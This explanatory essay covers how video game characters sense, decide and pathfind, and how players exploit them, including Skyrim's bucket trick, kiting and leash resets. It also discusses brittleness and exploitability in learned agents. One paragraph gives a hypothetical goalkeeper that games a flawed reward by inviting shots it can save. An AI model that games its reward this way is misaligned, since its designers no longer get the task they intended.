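# Video game AI exploits and what they show about brittle AI agents

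## How game characters and learned agents see, move and decide

Most video games contain characters that no person controls, such as guards, shopkeepers, rival footballers and enemy soldiers. Developers call the code that runs them game AI. In most commercial games this code consists of hand-written rules, and a character that follows such rules is a scripted agent. A learned agent is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour was learned in training. Learned agents play Go and the team battle game Dota 2, and outside games they drive taxis and operate computers.

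An exploit is a repeatable way to gain an advantage from behaviour the designers did not intend. Players have found exploits against scripted agents for decades, and learned agents can be exploited too. An agent is brittle if it does well in the situations its makers prepared for but fails badly in others that a person would consider almost the same. Whether scripted and learned agents are brittle for the same reasons depends on how each uses the state of its world to choose an action.

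Developers rarely build scripted agents to win. Dill (2013) wrote in *What is Game AI?* that their one purpose is to create a compelling experience for the player. A guard nobody could sneak past would ruin a stealth game, so developers give guards some weaknesses on purpose.

### One guard, one update

Many times a second a game recomputes its world, and at intervals each character gets an update, in which the code refreshes what the character knows and picks what it does next. Take a guard in a stealth game. The program holds the player's exact position, so programmers have to construct the guard's ignorance. (In games without stealth they often don't bother: Khatib (2014), in *Examining the Essential Building Blocks of Stealth Play*, noted that opponents there tend to know the complete state of the game at all times.)

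CryEngine's *Sensory Models*, documentation for an older version of a commercial game engine, describes one such routine, which starts with the test that needs the least computation. The code compares the player's distance with the guard's sight range and drops any target that is too far away. It then checks whether the player is inside the guard's vision cone, a region that starts at the guard's head and widens in the direction the guard faces. This check is a simple calculation on two directions, the one the guard faces and the one from guard to player. A 90-degree cone reaches 45 degrees to either side. The last test, the line-of-sight check, needs the most computation. The engine traces one ray from the guard's head to the player's head, and if the ray hits a solid obstacle on the way, the guard does not see the player.

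A single ray is a crude test of whether a character can see the player. A player whose head is behind a crate counts as hidden even with both legs in plain view. The well-known trick of putting a bucket over a shopkeeper's head in the role-playing game Skyrim exploits this kind of check. Some later games check more of the body. Thompson's *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game* reports that the code in Splinter Cell and The Last of Us counts how many of the player's body parts are visible, and that the count affects how quickly a character notices the player.

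In CryEngine, passing all three tests does not by itself mean that a guard has detected the player. Each guard has a suspicion meter for the player that runs from 0 to 10 and rises with every update in which the tests succeed. The size of the rise depends mainly on distance. The meter fills almost at once when the player is close and barely moves when the player is at the edge of the sight range. The engine halves the rate if the player's eyes are less than a metre off the ground, as when crouching, and halves it again if the player is motionless. The guard detects the player when the meter reaches 10. If the player slips out of view before then, the meter drains towards 0. CryEngine's designers wanted players to advance, pause, let the meter drain and move on. Waiting for a guard to calm down is therefore ordinary play, although it can look much like an exploit to an observer.

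Hearing is even cruder, because simulating how real sound bends and reflects takes too much computation. In the Unreal engine, a character can hear a noise if the game's code reports it as an event and it happens within the character's hearing range, according to Epic Games' *AI Perception in Unreal Engine*. Guards can't hear a crash if nobody wrote a noise event for it. Thompson explained that developers also make the location of a sound imprecise, so that a guard walks near the source rather than to the exact spot.

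After updating a guard's senses, a game usually chooses the guard's next action with a state machine. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), defines a state machine as a finite set of states, transitions triggered by particular events, and the actions that belong to each state. Khatib described the version in the Metal Gear Solid series. Detection switches the area to an alert phase, in which more guards arrive and chase the player. If the player stays out of sight for long enough, an evasion phase follows, and the guards search around the player's last known position. In the caution phase that comes next, the guards return to patrol but the reinforcements remain. Normal patrol then resumes, with the guards as oblivious as they were at the start.

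In the shooter F.E.A.R., a planner rather than a state machine chooses each character's behaviour by searching for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. Orkin (2004), in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, described how sensors write facts into each character's working memory, with confidence values between 0 and 1, and how the planner reads those facts instead of checking the game world directly. To save processing time, many sensors run only intermittently; the one that looks for places to take cover runs three times a second. A character can therefore act briefly on out-of-date information.

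When the guard decides to investigate a noise, it plans a route on a navigation mesh, a map of the walkable surfaces divided into polygons. In Recast Navigation, a toolset that ships in the Unity, Unreal and Godot engines, a search first finds a strip of adjoining polygons from start to goal. A second step shortens the path within that strip into a series of straight segments for the character to follow. The mesh is built for one type of body, with a set radius, height, maximum slope and maximum step height. It also trades some accuracy for speed. Because the guard is limited to this simplified map and the player isn't, the player may be able to jump to a ledge that the map leaves out.

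### A learned agent in the same terms

For both kinds of agent, the observation is the part of the world's state that the agent receives at a given moment, and the policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns observations into actions. The guard's vision tests and noise events supply its observation, and its state machine and route search make up its policy.

In the football game EA SPORTS FC 25, a state machine inside a larger one controlled the goalkeeper's positioning, and its abrupt switches between states were visible on screen. In the EA paper, Sestini and colleagues replaced the inner state machine with a neural network of about 300,000 adjustable numbers and left the rest of the goalkeeper scripted. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it so that actions that led to more numerical reward become more likely. The network picks one action every five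 frames (a frame is a single image on the screen), which takes 170 millionths of a second on the slowest hardware the team tested. The trained goalkeeper's save ratio was 10% higher than the scripted one's, and playtesters found it more believable.

The same team trained soldiers in Battlefield 6 to move around obstacles. One version senses its surroundings through a fan of 24 rays, dense enough to find every obstacle within ten metres. Another gets a 50-by-50 grid that marks terrain, obstacles and the destination. The scripted guard also uses rays and maps, so a learned agent can have all the same blind spots, because training improves how it uses its observations but doesn't add information to them.

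Training changes where the gaps in a policy come from. A programmer can read a state machine and notice that it has no rule for some case, but a network produces an action for every observation, and how sensible that action is depends a good deal on the observations it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it faces later. Game-playing agents face a particular form of it because many learn by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Self-play provides an endless supply of well-matched opponents, but the agent never practises against strategies that the copies don't try, even those a person could easily think of.

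### Same observation, same response

A guard looking at an empty doorway sees the same thing whether nobody is behind the wall or the player ducked behind it a second ago. Researchers call this perceptual aliasing, which *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) defines as more than one state of the world corresponding to the same observation. An agent without memory has a policy that takes only the current observation as input, so such a guard has to treat both situations alike.

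Randomising does not solve this problem. A memoryless policy can choose its actions at random, a case that *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) treats at length, but it must use the same probabilities at both doorways. Suppose the two situations are equally common, and that searching is right in one and patrolling is right in the other. A guard that searches with probability p and otherwise patrols is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p.

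Memory gives an agent a second input alongside its current observation. A simple scheme in *Learning Policies with External Memory* attaches a few memory bits to the observation, so the same view can lead to different actions when the bits differ. Recurrent neural networks store memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers carried from step to step. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), the agent chooses its action from the observation o and the hidden state φ, then computes the next hidden state from the same two. Scripted guards have a simpler form of memory. When a CryEngine enemy loses sight of a target, the engine moves the target to a list of remembered targets, where it stays until it expires.

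So a guard with memory can search behind the wall. It still can't distinguish between two situations if everything it has observed is the same in both. For example, if the player hid before the guard arrived, memory won't tell the guard that the player is there. Storing a fact also doesn't ensure that the guard will use it well. Dill called line-of-sight checks fairly straightforward, but thought it was much harder to make a character remember what it saw and make predictions from that.

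### Who exploits what

The word "exploit" covers three different relations, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

A player exploits a character when the game program runs exactly as written but the character's senses or rules produce a response that helps the player. The bucket trick is one example, and a striker's run that always draws the goalkeeper the wrong way would be another. Using a learned policy doesn't prevent this. Sestini and colleagues expect players to find repeatable ways to score against their trained goalkeeper. They developed a way to retrain it against a particular exploit in two to four hours, but warn that doing so repeatedly raises the risk that the network loses some of what it had already learned.

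A player can also exploit the game program itself, which need not involve any character. The player gets the program's stored variables into a combination the designers did not foresee, and walks through a wall or ends up at the closing credits. Such unintended behaviour of the program is called a glitch. Speedrunners, who race to finish games as fast as possible, are the main collectors of glitches.

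A trained agent can also exploit its own task through a flaw in the reward its designers wrote, without anyone attacking the agent. Suppose they reward a goalkeeper for each save but forget to penalise goals. Training could well produce a keeper that stands aside to invite shots, saves the weak ones and lets in the rest, because this earns a high reward. The relations can also overlap, as when an agent in training discovers a glitch that earns points.

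### Average case, worst case and exploitability

An agent's average-case performance is its mean result over a stated range of opponents or situations, and its worst-case performance is its lowest result in that range. An agent can do acceptably on average and very poorly in the worst case, even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A policy might play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

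| Opponent always plays | Policy's average result per round |
| --- | --- |
| Rock | 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = +0.25 |

An opponent who picks at random plays each move a third of the time, so the policy averages 0 a round. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses 0.25 a round on average.

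Exploitability measures how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy than against perfect play. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives it as the value of the game (the result when both sides play perfectly) minus the policy's worst-case result. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so the exploitability here is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Playing each move a third of the time has exploitability 0, while playing rock every time has exploitability 1. Every policy averages 0 against a random opponent, so testing against one can't show these differences.

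Testing an agent against a strong opponent can miss much of its weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature poker game for research, and matched it against a much stronger program. The agent lost 0.72 units a game. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.4 units a game from it, slightly more than such an opponent would win from a player who chooses every action at random. The strong program won less because it played good poker without searching for this agent's particular faults.

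Computing exploitability exactly means going through the whole tree of possible play, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly 10^170 decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead train an opponent against the fixed agent and measure how much the opponent wins, though a low result may only mean that the opponent did not learn enough. They also point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also measuring how hard the weakness was to find, for example by how much training the opponent needed.

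Most evidence on exploits is less exact than this. Player reports, glitch catalogues and incident records show that a failure happened, but seldom how often it would recur. Public matches and controlled experiments on learned agents can measure a weakness. Trials of search methods test whether the techniques that uncover exploits in games also work on other AI systems.

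## Player and developer reports: characters whose sight is blocked or fooled

Skyrim came out on 11 November 2011, and players found the same day that a character with a bucket over its head does not see the player commit crimes. Pobatti (2011), in *Crime trick, you won't believe this*, a post on a fan forum, explained how to lift a bucket or pot and put it over a character's head, and referred readers to a YouTube video by a player called Vojteek. Cork (2011), in *In Skyrim, Bucket + Head = The Perfect Crime*, also reported the trick that day, for the magazine Game Informer, and mentioned other videos in which players went on to assassinate characters.

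The usual victim is a shopkeeper. The Escapist's *Skyrim bucket robbery is a testament to player creativity* describes robbing Belethor, who keeps up his sales patter with a basket over his head while the player takes his stock. If the basket falls off before the player has finished, they can put it back on.

The bucket blocks the line-of-sight check because loose objects in Skyrim stay solid wherever the player puts them. A ray from the shopkeeper's eyes hits the inside of the bucket instead of the player. The *Sneak* page on UESPWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the game, also explains that items can block a character's cone of vision.

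It's less obvious why Belethor doesn't react to the bucket itself. KitGuru's *Stealing in Skyrim just place a pot over peoples heads* remarked that having a pot put on your head should raise a little suspicion. A person would notice the sudden darkness and feel the bucket. But the sight check only determines whether the player is visible, so it doesn't register darkness, and it seems that nobody wrote a response to an object on the head. According to UESPWiki, a sneaking player is detected at once if an enemy or ally bumps into them, but that rule covers the player's body, not things the player is holding. Picking up the bucket isn't a crime either. One person who replied to Pobatti was pleased that characters no longer turned violent when a player moved things around.

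Forum users disagreed about whether Bethesda, the game's developer, had planned the trick. One took it as proof that someone on the team had thought of it, and another blamed the testers for missing something so obvious. FRVR's *The Elder Scrolls V* (2025) reports that Bruce Nesmith, Skyrim's lead designer, called the trick "completely an accident" in a podcast interview. He did not think anyone had even tried putting a bucket on a character's head during development, but he said he knows exactly why it happens. Bukowski's *Secret of Skyrim's most famous exploit revealed* reports that the team enjoyed the videos when they appeared.

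### The detection formula

UESPWiki documents how Skyrim works out how easy the player is to detect. With the unmodified game's constants filled in, the formula is:

detection value = −15 + (S + V + N) × (1 − d/2500)² + (N − P)

S is a sound factor, V is a visual factor, N is the observer's skill factor, and P is the player's sneaking skill factor. d is the distance between the observer and the player in game units. A higher value means the player is easier to detect. The squared bracket shrinks with distance and reaches zero at 2,500 units.

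The sound factor includes movement noise, which is 12 plus half the weight of the player's armour. Movement noise doubles if the player runs and drops to zero if the player stands still. Attacks and most spells add more noise. If there is no line of sight between the player and the observer, the game multiplies the whole sound factor by 0.3. The visual factor depends on light, on invisibility spells and on whether the player is inside the observer's cone of vision.

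The following numbers are invented. A player in armour of weight 10 walks around a shop, 250 units from the shopkeeper, so S is 17 and the distance multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81. Let V be 40, N 10 and P 20, and suppose the shopkeeper notices the player whenever the value is above 0. It's unclear whether a bucket also counts as a break in line of sight when the game calculates the sound factor, so the table gives both possibilities.

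| | Eyes uncovered | Bucket on, full hearing | Bucket on, hearing × 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound (S) | 17 | 17 | 5.1 |
| Visual (V) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Observer's skill (N) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (S + V + N) × 0.81 | 54.3 | 21.9 | 12.2 |
| −15 + (N − P) | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Detection value | 29.3 | −3.1 | −12.8 |

Losing the visual term is enough to bring the total below zero, even though the player is just as close and still making noise, and the shopkeeper is just as skilled. If the player ran, S would be 34 and the middle column's value would rise to 10.6, so the shopkeeper would notice. The last column's value would still be negative, at −8.6, because there the bucket also muffles hearing.

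V drops from 40 to 0 between one update and the next, though the customer has hardly moved. A person would take that as a strong hint that something was wrong, but the formula uses only the current values, so the result is the same as if the customer had been out of sight all along. According to UESPWiki, characters who have already been suspicious of the player spot them more easily afterwards, but an ordinary customer has given the shopkeeper no cause for suspicion.

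### Later games, and what such reports can show

PC Gamer's *Tragic* reports that the trick survived Skyrim's many re-releases and also worked in Bethesda's Fallout 4. Its writer tried a bucket, a cardboard box, plastic bins and a trash can on nearly a dozen characters in Starfield, Bethesda's later space game. The characters put up with all of these but still detected the thefts. FRVR also found that buckets don't help in Starfield. Starfield Portal, a fan site, reported the opposite, based on a TikTok video in which a player robs a character wearing a cooking pot on its head.

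Both accounts could be true. PC Gamer didn't list cooking pots among the objects it tried, and allowed that there might be some other way to block a character's vision. Bethesda could also have changed the game between the two reports. Or the character in the video may have missed the theft for some unrelated reason, which a second video of the same theft without the pot would have helped to rule out. PC Gamer's test seems the better evidence, because it covered several characters and reported failures. (Starfield Portal also wrote that Bethesda had made Skyrim's characters shake buckets off, and that players then switched to larger ones. That is hard to square with PC Gamer's account.)

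Case reports like these are good evidence that a failure exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. One clear video is enough to show the failure, and anyone who owns the game can repeat the trick and vary it until they understand how it works. But players post the robbery that worked, and rarely the attempts in which the bucket slid off or the shopkeeper noticed. Nobody can calculate from these reports how often the trick fails, or what share of game characters have a comparable blind spot. Some of the claims aren't first-hand. One person in Pobatti's thread, who was still waiting for patches before playing Skyrim, wrote that you could commit murder as noisily as you liked in front of a character with a bucket on its head.

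### How Thief's guards see and hear

Stealth is optional in Skyrim, but the whole of Thief: The Dark Project (1998) depends on it, so the guards have elaborate senses. Tom Leonard, the lead programmer, described them in 2003, and *Tekoälyn vaikutus haastavuuteen hiiviskelypeleissä* (Ahapainen, 2020), a Finnish master's thesis on stealth games, goes through his account in detail.

Every object of interest in Thief has a visibility value based on its lighting, movement and exposure. This value is the same for every observer. The code bases the player's lighting on the brightness of the floor nearby, so players can judge their safety by looking at the ground. Each guard has several vision cones in a fixed order, and the first one that contains the player determines how strongly the guard responds to the visibility value. Leonard's example has five cones, including one that points backwards and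 is sensitive to movement, which lets a guard sense a player who follows too closely.

Sounds travel through the level's rooms and corridors and reach a guard from a realistic direction. The code compares what the guard sees with what it hears, picks one as dominant, and stores the result in a record called a sense link. Each link ties the guard to a person or place and holds the time, the location and how certain the guard is. Guards can share these links through speech, within limits.

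When a guard's awareness rises, the change takes effect only after a short delay, so a player can step out of the shadows for a moment without alerting the guard. Awareness falls gradually, through the levels in between. If a guard loses track of the player, the code for a while gives the guard some information about the player that it did not sense, so the guard appears to work out where the player went. This is cheating, strictly speaking, but it addresses a common complaint that game characters forget the player as soon as the player steps round a corner.

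A bucket would probably do less against such a guard, because hearing feeds into the sense link separately and the free knowledge would cover the first moments of blindness. Thief's guards have a different weakness, however. In the essay *AI Follies*, the programmer Shamus (2009) described crouching in a dark doorway with a brightly lit room behind him. The guard in front of him should have seen a perfect silhouette but saw nothing. Leonard's design explains why, since a visibility value that is the same for every observer can't account for what is behind the player from one guard's point of view. Shamus proposed extending the sight ray past the player to whatever it hits next and comparing the two light levels, but he suspected that this would only move the failure somewhere else.

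### How Blacklist's guards use context

Walsh's *Modeling Perception and Awareness in Tom Clancy's Splinter Cell Blacklist* covers four kinds of perception in the 2013 game: sight, hearing, awareness of surroundings and awareness of social context. Ahapainen's thesis summarises how each works.

Blacklist keeps a vision cone for what is right in front of a guard and adds large coffin-shaped zones for distant and peripheral vision. How long detection takes depends on the zone the player is in, the player's distance and posture, the difficulty setting and the type of guard. Graded zones address a weakness found in simpler games. *How to build a robust and reusable AI Sensory System* (Sommeregger, 2013) points out that characters in those games see an object completely or not at all, and that players learn to exploit the total blindness beyond the end of the cone.

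The code also traces rays from the guard to eight points on the player's body and requires a certain number of those points to be visible, depending on the player's posture. The extra rays help when an obstacle is near the player, but something wrapped around the guard's eyes, such as a bucket, would block all eight because they all start from the guard.

Blacklist takes much more context into account than Skyrim's formula does. The level contains a map of its rooms and the doors and windows that join them. The code uses this map to measure how far a sound has travelled, and guards use it to cover important doors. If someone opens a door or breaks a lamp, the game creates an event, and the first guard to notice it may investigate. Guards also notice when the player has made a colleague disappear. These rules prevent many tricks, such as removing the guards one at a time while the others carry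 on as usual.

The guards' senses still have gaps. While guards are relaxed, their vision zones turn with their bodies and not their heads, so they see nothing new when they glance over a shoulder. Guards who are off screen and far enough away often hear slightly less well than guards the player can see. In principle, a player could exploit this by turning the camera away before making a noise.

### Four causes

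The failures in these reports have four main causes, not counting route-finding tricks, which work even on guards who can see the player.

The first is reliance on a single sense. Ahapainen notes that in stealth games, noise usually only alerts a guard, who must then see the player to detect them. Anything that blocks the guard's sight therefore prevents detection, however much noise the player makes. Skyrim does add sound to the detection total, but if a bucket also triggers the 0.3 multiplier, one failed check weakens both sight and hearing.

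Characters also draw no conclusions from missing input. When Belethor can no longer see his customer, he carries on as if the customer had left. Programmers can write such inferences, as they did for the guards in Blacklist who notice missing colleagues, but they write them for one kind of absence at a time, so a rule about missing colleagues doesn't help a guard whose view is blocked.

Some characters detect the player but quickly forget, which is a different problem from blocked or fooled sight. In Metal Gear Solid, for example, guards return to normal patrol after a failed search. Skyrim players use this forgetting to train their skills. UESPWiki describes hitting a character from hiding, healing it, waiting until it is unaware of the player again and repeating, and says this works even on bandits. For practising on the player's own companions, it recommends waiting until they have finished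 scolding the player.

The last cause is that the characters have no model of what the player is trying to do. Lifting a bucket is harmless and so is putting it down, and no rule connects the two acts with the theft that follows. Another player in Pobatti's thread had the companion Lydia steal something. The guards did nothing, although they had come to arrest the player for the player's own thefts. That is a single report from one version of the game, and its author suggested that others try it. (Robotaxis that stop when someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet may have a similar gap.)

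These problems need different repairs. Better hearing would help a shopkeeper with a bucket on his head, but not the bandit who has forgotten being stabbed a minute ago.

### Limited on purpose

Many game designers would say that most of these cases aren't failures, because guards are meant to have weaknesses. Shamus says it feels like cheating when an enemy spots a motionless player fifty metres away out of the corner of its eye. Sommeregger makes a similar point about a guard who raises the alarm after glimpsing a small part of the player. We Make Stuff For Fun's *Understanding the Player Experience, Part 3* quotes Leonard as wanting to hold players "on the cusp" of being found, which isn't possible if guards react instantly.

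Players also need to know where the limits are. Paul Neurath, who founded the studio behind Thief, recalled in an interview reported by Game Developer that the team didn't fully understand this at first and had to find a clear way to show players how visible they were. According to CritPoints' *Stealth Game Spotting Deconstruction* (2015), the developer of the stealth game Monaco went further and wanted detection to be a plain yes or no wherever possible, because beginners find it hard to act with confidence when detection comes in degrees. Once players have learned exactly where a guard's perception ends, they can exploit it, which is largely how stealth games are meant to be played.

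This explains much of the behaviour above. Thief's reaction delay and Blacklist's poor off-screen hearing are there to be fair to the player, and guards who never gave up a search would make a single mistake very hard to recover from. Fairness also partly explains why guards miss the silhouette in the doorway. Players can read the brightness of the floor at a glance, but they would struggle to judge their contrast against the background as each guard sees it.

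The space pirates in the comic stealth game Skin Deep had some blind spots by design and another by accident. The developers wanted the pirates to be lovably dim but predictable, according to Blendo Games' *Skin Deep* (2025). They gave relaxed pirates large blind spots at the sides so that players could sneak up on them, and shrank those blind spots in combat. They also attached the main vision area, roughly a rectangle, to each pirate's head, so it tilted when the pirate looked up or down, and the pirate could miss a player standing directly in front. The developers thought this made the pirates' eyes feel broken, and fixed it by adding a half-circle of vision that always faces forward.

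The bucket trick belongs in the same category as the tilted head. Bethesda's designers presumably wanted solid objects to block sight, which is fair, since a player who hides behind a wall should be hidden. But fairness doesn't explain why the rule had no exception for an object on the observer's own head. By Nesmith's account, nobody had considered that case. Bethesda left the trick in for years, and plenty of players loved it, but the later decision to keep it doesn't make the original gap deliberate. Designers also don't treat every kind of blindness as fair. In the talk *Can You See Me Now?*, Ubisoft developer Martel warned that characters who miss obvious stimuli can break entire gameplay systems.

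A player who sees a guard miss something usually can't tell whether the designers intended it, so it takes a developer to confirm it. Nesmith was speaking from memory fourteen years after release, but he had little reason to invent an oversight.

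## Player and developer reports: characters caught by their own movement rules

Many game characters can detect the player but can't respond effectively because of their movement rules. Players were already exploiting such rules in the arcade games of the early 1980s. Developers have since patched many of these exploits, but several of the patches created new ones.

### How a character plans a route

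A* (pronounced "A star") is a common search method for planning routes. Red Blob Games' *Introduction to the A* Algorithm* (2014) explains that it works on a graph, a set of locations and the connections between them. On a navigation mesh, the locations are polygons, and polygons that share an edge are connected. For each location it reaches, A* adds together the length of the route from the start and an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always continues from the location with the lowest total. The route it finds is the shortest on the graph if the estimate is never too high.

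In the grid below, a guard in square B1 has to reach a player in B5, moving only up, down, left or right. Each square shows the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps left, which is the number of rows and columns still to cross, ignoring walls.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | wall | | |
| B | guard, 0 + 4 | 1 + 3 | wall | 5 + 1 | player, 6 + 0 |
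| C | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 |

B2 has a total of only 4, so the search continues from there first and runs into the wall. The other numbered squares all have a total of 6. The search works through them, gets past the wall at C3 and reaches the player in six steps, without having to continue from A4 or A5.

Suppose that another piece of wall closes C3. The search explores all six squares on the guard's side without reaching the goal, so it fails. According to Epic Games, a failed search in the Unreal engine returns a path that ends at the polygon nearest the goal. On the grid that is B2, so the guard would walk up to the wall and stand there.

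### The treasure fox

Red Blob Games also notes that A* has no information beyond the graph, such as the size of an area, unless programmers add it. Skyrim uses a different movement rule, which shows what can happen when a game counts pieces of the map but ignores their size.

For almost a decade, Skyrim players argued over whether a wild fox will lead you to treasure. Joel Burgess, a former level designer on the game, settled much of the argument on Twitter, as PC Gamer's *Skyrim's 'treasure fox' myth has been explained* reports. Skyrim has several grades of route-finding. A bandit in a fight gets the one that uses the most computation, which runs many times a second, while a trader walking across the far side of the world gets an update every several minutes. Foxes get something in between because they only run away.

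A fleeing fox tries to get 100 triangles of the navigation mesh away from the player, regardless of the actual distance. Open wilderness has a few big triangles. Camps and ruins have many small ones because there is more detail to walk around, so a fox can get 100 triangles away much more easily there. The designers had also filled those places with treasure.

A count of triangles approximates distance well only where the triangles are about the same size. Burgess says nobody planned the result. He explained why foxes tend to head for such places but gave no figures for how often they reach loot, and PC Gamer warns that a fox may just as easily lead you to a cave bear.

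### Standing where a monster can't go

If the player in the sealed grid has a bow, they can easily shoot the guard at B2. Players of the online game Old School RuneScape call a position like the player's a safespot, and monsters fail to reach some safespots even when a route exists. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Pathfinding* explains that the game searches for a route for the player, whereas a monster just moves diagonally towards its target and then straight. According to Old School RuneScape Fandom Wiki's *Safe spot*, monsters don't go round an obstacle if that would mean moving away from the target, and large ones such as dragons also get stuck on corners. On the grid, a monster like this would walk from B1 to B2 and stop there even if C3 were open.

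Safespots work because the game has different rules for attacks and movement. Arrows and spells can cross obstacles that block monsters, and so can a halberd, which Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Attack range* lists as reaching two squares. The monster's rules work only if it can reach anyone who can hit it.

In the online game World of Warcraft, a monster that can't reach its target goes into evade mode, in which it is immune to all attacks and regains its health. Wowpedia describes this as a way to discourage players from exploiting terrain. Guild Wars 2 also makes enemies invulnerable when they can't reach their target, according to Guild Wars 2 Wiki's *Line of sight*.

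Evade mode ended free kills but gave players a way to escape. Ordinary monsters in World of Warcraft's dungeons generally don't abandon a chase, but Warcraft Wiki's *Leash* describes how a player can jump onto an object the monsters can't climb and wait. The monsters come as close as they can, stand there for a while and then drop the player from their list of targets.

Some monsters in the game instead teleport to a player they can't reach, which players call snapping. Warcraft Wiki links to a video of tournament competitors using snapping to their advantage, presumably because it moves monsters faster than walking does. In the forum post *BUG PSA*, a player reported a misfire in which a monster snapped to their group from a different level of the building and killed two of them while in evade mode. In that mode, it should have been immune to anything they did.

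Other enemies teleport the player to themselves. Mein-MMO's *WoW* describes a player who used a spell to control an undead guard, then started a boss fight elsewhere in the dungeon. When the spell ran out, the guard ran back to its original position but stayed in the fight. The guard and the boss were too far apart for the player to be near both, so each kept teleporting the player to itself, and the group lost.

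In the Skyreach dungeon, players found that standing at the edge of a platform made the birds that were supposed to join the fight appear underneath the boss and fall off the map. Blizzard, the game's developer, used a blunter remedy here than in other cases. Emma reported in *Blizzard Fixes Skyreach “Tech” With Instant Group Wipe* that the game now kills the whole group if anyone tries it.

### Kiting

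Even without an unreachable ledge, a player can safely attack a slower monster by kiting it, which means staying just out of its range while attacking. Suppose a player runs at 7 metres a second and has cast a spell that slows a monster to half that speed. The player must stand still for two seconds to cast an attack, and in that time the monster gets 7 metres closer. The player then runs for two seconds to restore the distance, and can repeat this until the monster dies. If the monster also moved at 7 metres a second, the player could not regain the lost distance by running.

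The monster's chase rule works only if running at the target eventually brings it within reach. A person in the monster's place would notice after a few rounds that the gap wasn't closing, and hide or leave.

In World of Warcraft's Classic versions, which recreate earlier states of the game, strong players used kiting to kill dungeon monsters while weak players paid gold to join the group and collect experience points. In *Adjustments to Dungeon Creature Behavior and Group XP*, Kaivax (2022) announced for Blizzard that dungeon monsters would become much harder to slow and kite endlessly, and that groups whose members had very different levels would earn less experience. Blizzard had found similar changes on other servers "very effective" against these services, though it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the monsters' behaviour and how much from the reduced experience. Blizzard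 made both changes again on its Hardcore servers, where a character's death is permanent, according to its *Adventures in Classic Hardcore*. Some players worried that making monsters harder to slow would hurt honest groups too, since groups also slow monsters to retreat from a fight they're losing.

### Leashes and resets

Most online games limit how far a monster will chase a player, and players call this limit a leash. A monster that reaches the limit runs home and resets to full health. Allakhazam's *Leash (WoW)* traces the rule to problems in older games such as EverQuest, where players fled into another zone and left a crowd of monsters to walk slowly back. The monsters could attack other players on the way. They also returned at different times, so players could split up a group meant to fight together.

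In World of Warcraft Classic, a "leash" makes monsters give up a chase. Navak (2019), in *Leash Behavior & Kiting Mobs*, tested it in a trial version of the game and concluded that it depends mainly on time, although many players thought it depended on distance. Navak walked slowly and in zigzags, covering less ground than usual. Monsters below level 30 gave up after about 11 seconds, and those at level 50 or above after about 15. Any hostile act by the player restarted the clock. Navak had once led a character called Gamon to the distant region of Silithus by casting a curse on him every ten seconds. These are one player's measurements, and Navak couldn't fully explain a couple of exceptions, but other players could easily repeat the tests.

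When a player gets beyond a character's leash limit, the game responds as if the player had stopped fighting, and players can exploit this from inside or outside the limit. In the Classic raid Zul'Gurub, a group that is losing to certain bosses can run out of the area to make the boss reset, and try again. Warcraft Wiki calls this a common strategy. The designers seem to have expected it, because another character then warns the boss about the mortals' trap.

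Leashes also made it possible again to split groups of monsters, which they were meant to prevent. Each monster in a linked group could reset separately, so a player could keep hitting one while the others went home. One player admitted to separating a centaur boss from his guards this way. Blizzard's *Bugfix for Solenor the Slayer and Other Enemies* announced that hitting any member would now keep the whole group in pursuit, and that players could therefore lead the entire group across a zone. Several players asked for the old behaviour back because they had relied on it to finish quests alone, but Blizzard replied that the fix restored the original game's behaviour.

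Monsters can also be vulnerable while walking back to where they started. In *Combat Bug when mob heads back to original location*, a player of a small online game reported that returning monsters didn't respond to attacks. The developer made them invincible and faster on the way back, and greatly increased their healing. According to UESP, monsters in The Elder Scrolls Online similarly regain full health and can't take damage until they are home.

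In Old School RuneScape, some monsters with long-range attacks neither fought nor retreated when a player lured them to the very edge of their territory. *Spider Retreat/Attack Change* (Suffud, 2015) quotes the developer's notice of a fix. The rules for fighting and retreating may each have seemed sensible on their own, but together they did not cover every position.

### Luring

In the shooter Doom, monsters' fireballs can hurt other monsters. A player can stand so that one monster is in another's line of fire, then wait for the rear monster to hit the front one. The injured monster then attacks the one that shot it, because it treats whoever hurt it as an enemy, regardless of where the shot was aimed. According to Doom Wiki's *Monster infighting*, monsters that only bite or punch can't start such fights by mistake, because their damage goes directly to the intended target. Barons of Hell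 and Hell knights are immune to each other's projectiles.

Doom's designers could have avoided this infighting. Giant Bomb notes that in the earlier Wolfenstein 3-D, enemies either held their fire when a comrade was in the way or shot harmlessly through him. Later designers encouraged players to exploit it. The manual for Quake, quoted in Quake Wiki's *Infighting*, says that some monsters hate one another and adds, "You can use this to your advantage".

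Players can also draw characters away from a good position. Enemies in Guild Wars 2 always try to keep their target in view, even if that means moving to a worse position, so an archer who would be safer at a distance follows a player round a corner and into sword range. Players later used a related lure, creep pulling, against OpenAI's learned Dota 2 bot.

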